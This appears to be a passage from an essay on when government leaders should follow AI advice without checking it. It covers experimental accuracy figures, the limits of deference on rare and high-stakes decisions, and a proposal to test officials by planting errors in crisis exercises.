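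The test makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from seeing something in an image incorrectly, which matters more for satellite pictures than for written reports. People got 90.8 percent right on the original version of each question, with one attempt and no tools, so the best models beat a typical person even on this test. Nobody measured how often a person would get 16 right in a row.

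### When it pays to follow without checking

A tool that is right more often than its user will improve the user's decisions on average, even if the user never checks it. Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice, and their figures support this more strongly than their phrase "cognitive surrender" suggests.

Let *a* be the share of questions on which the assistant is right. In the first experiment, people with access to it would score, on average,

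accuracy = 71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) percent

People without the assistant scored 45.8 percent, so access raised the average score if the assistant was right more than about 36 percent of the time. It was right about half the time, which gives an average of about 51 percent, so it helped people more than it hurt them. People with the bonus and feedback scored higher on their own than the others did, so the assistant had to be right about 53 percent of the time to help them. These calculations assume that people would use a more or less accurate assistant in the same way.

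Current models would get nearly all such questions right, so people who ignored their advice would make far more mistakes than people who followed it. Checking the advice can even lead to worse decisions. Suppose a tool gives good advice in 95 of 100 cases, and a tired official reviews it all. If the official corrects three of the five bad recommendations but replaces five good ones with something worse, 93 of the decisions will be good, compared with 95 if the official had accepted everything.

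Overload strengthens this case because a tool only has to do better than a tired minister with four minutes to decide, rather than a rested one with a free afternoon. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered people's unaided performance by 14 points, so even a mediocre adviser would have done better.

The argument depends on conditions that often fail at the top of a government. The tool has to be better on the cases that the leader decides. Subordinates settle the routine cases, so the leader sees the unusual ones, and a good average score may not apply to those. The Air Force's best planning program produced a higher share of viable plans than people did, but the problems were ones its developers had prepared it for.

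The tool's mistakes also can't do much more harm than the leader's. If a tool makes 5 mistakes in 100 decisions and a leader makes 15, the tool is the better choice only if its average mistake does less than three times as much harm. The harm from boarding a Chinese ship over imaginary nuclear components could have outweighed the benefit of years of slightly better decisions. A government can reduce this risk by checking every recommendation for an action that is hard to reverse and accepting most of the others, which also takes less attention than checking everything a little.

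Someone must also be able to measure whether the person or the tool is right more often. An ambulance service can do this by comparing thousands of calls with what happened to the patients. A prime minister may face two hostage crises in a career, and nobody learns how the rejected option would have turned out. Following advice without checking also doesn't prevent errors of omission, where a leader fails to act because the tool gave no warning.

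The best evidence would come from experienced officials, but there is very little of it. Kahn and colleagues call for experiments with mid- and late-career officers, whose habits may differ from those of cadets. No published experiment seems to have tested how ministers, generals or senior civil servants respond to AI advice that is sometimes wrong. Experience could make them rely on AI advice either less or more. People who are good at a task rely less on advice, but senior officials have also spent decades acting on short papers that other people wrote.

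Governments could test fairly cheaply how well officials catch a tool's errors, because they already hold crisis exercises. The organizers could plant a few wrong recommendations in the briefings and leave one serious problem out of the tool's alerts. They could then count how many of these errors the officials caught, first with one crisis under way and then with two.
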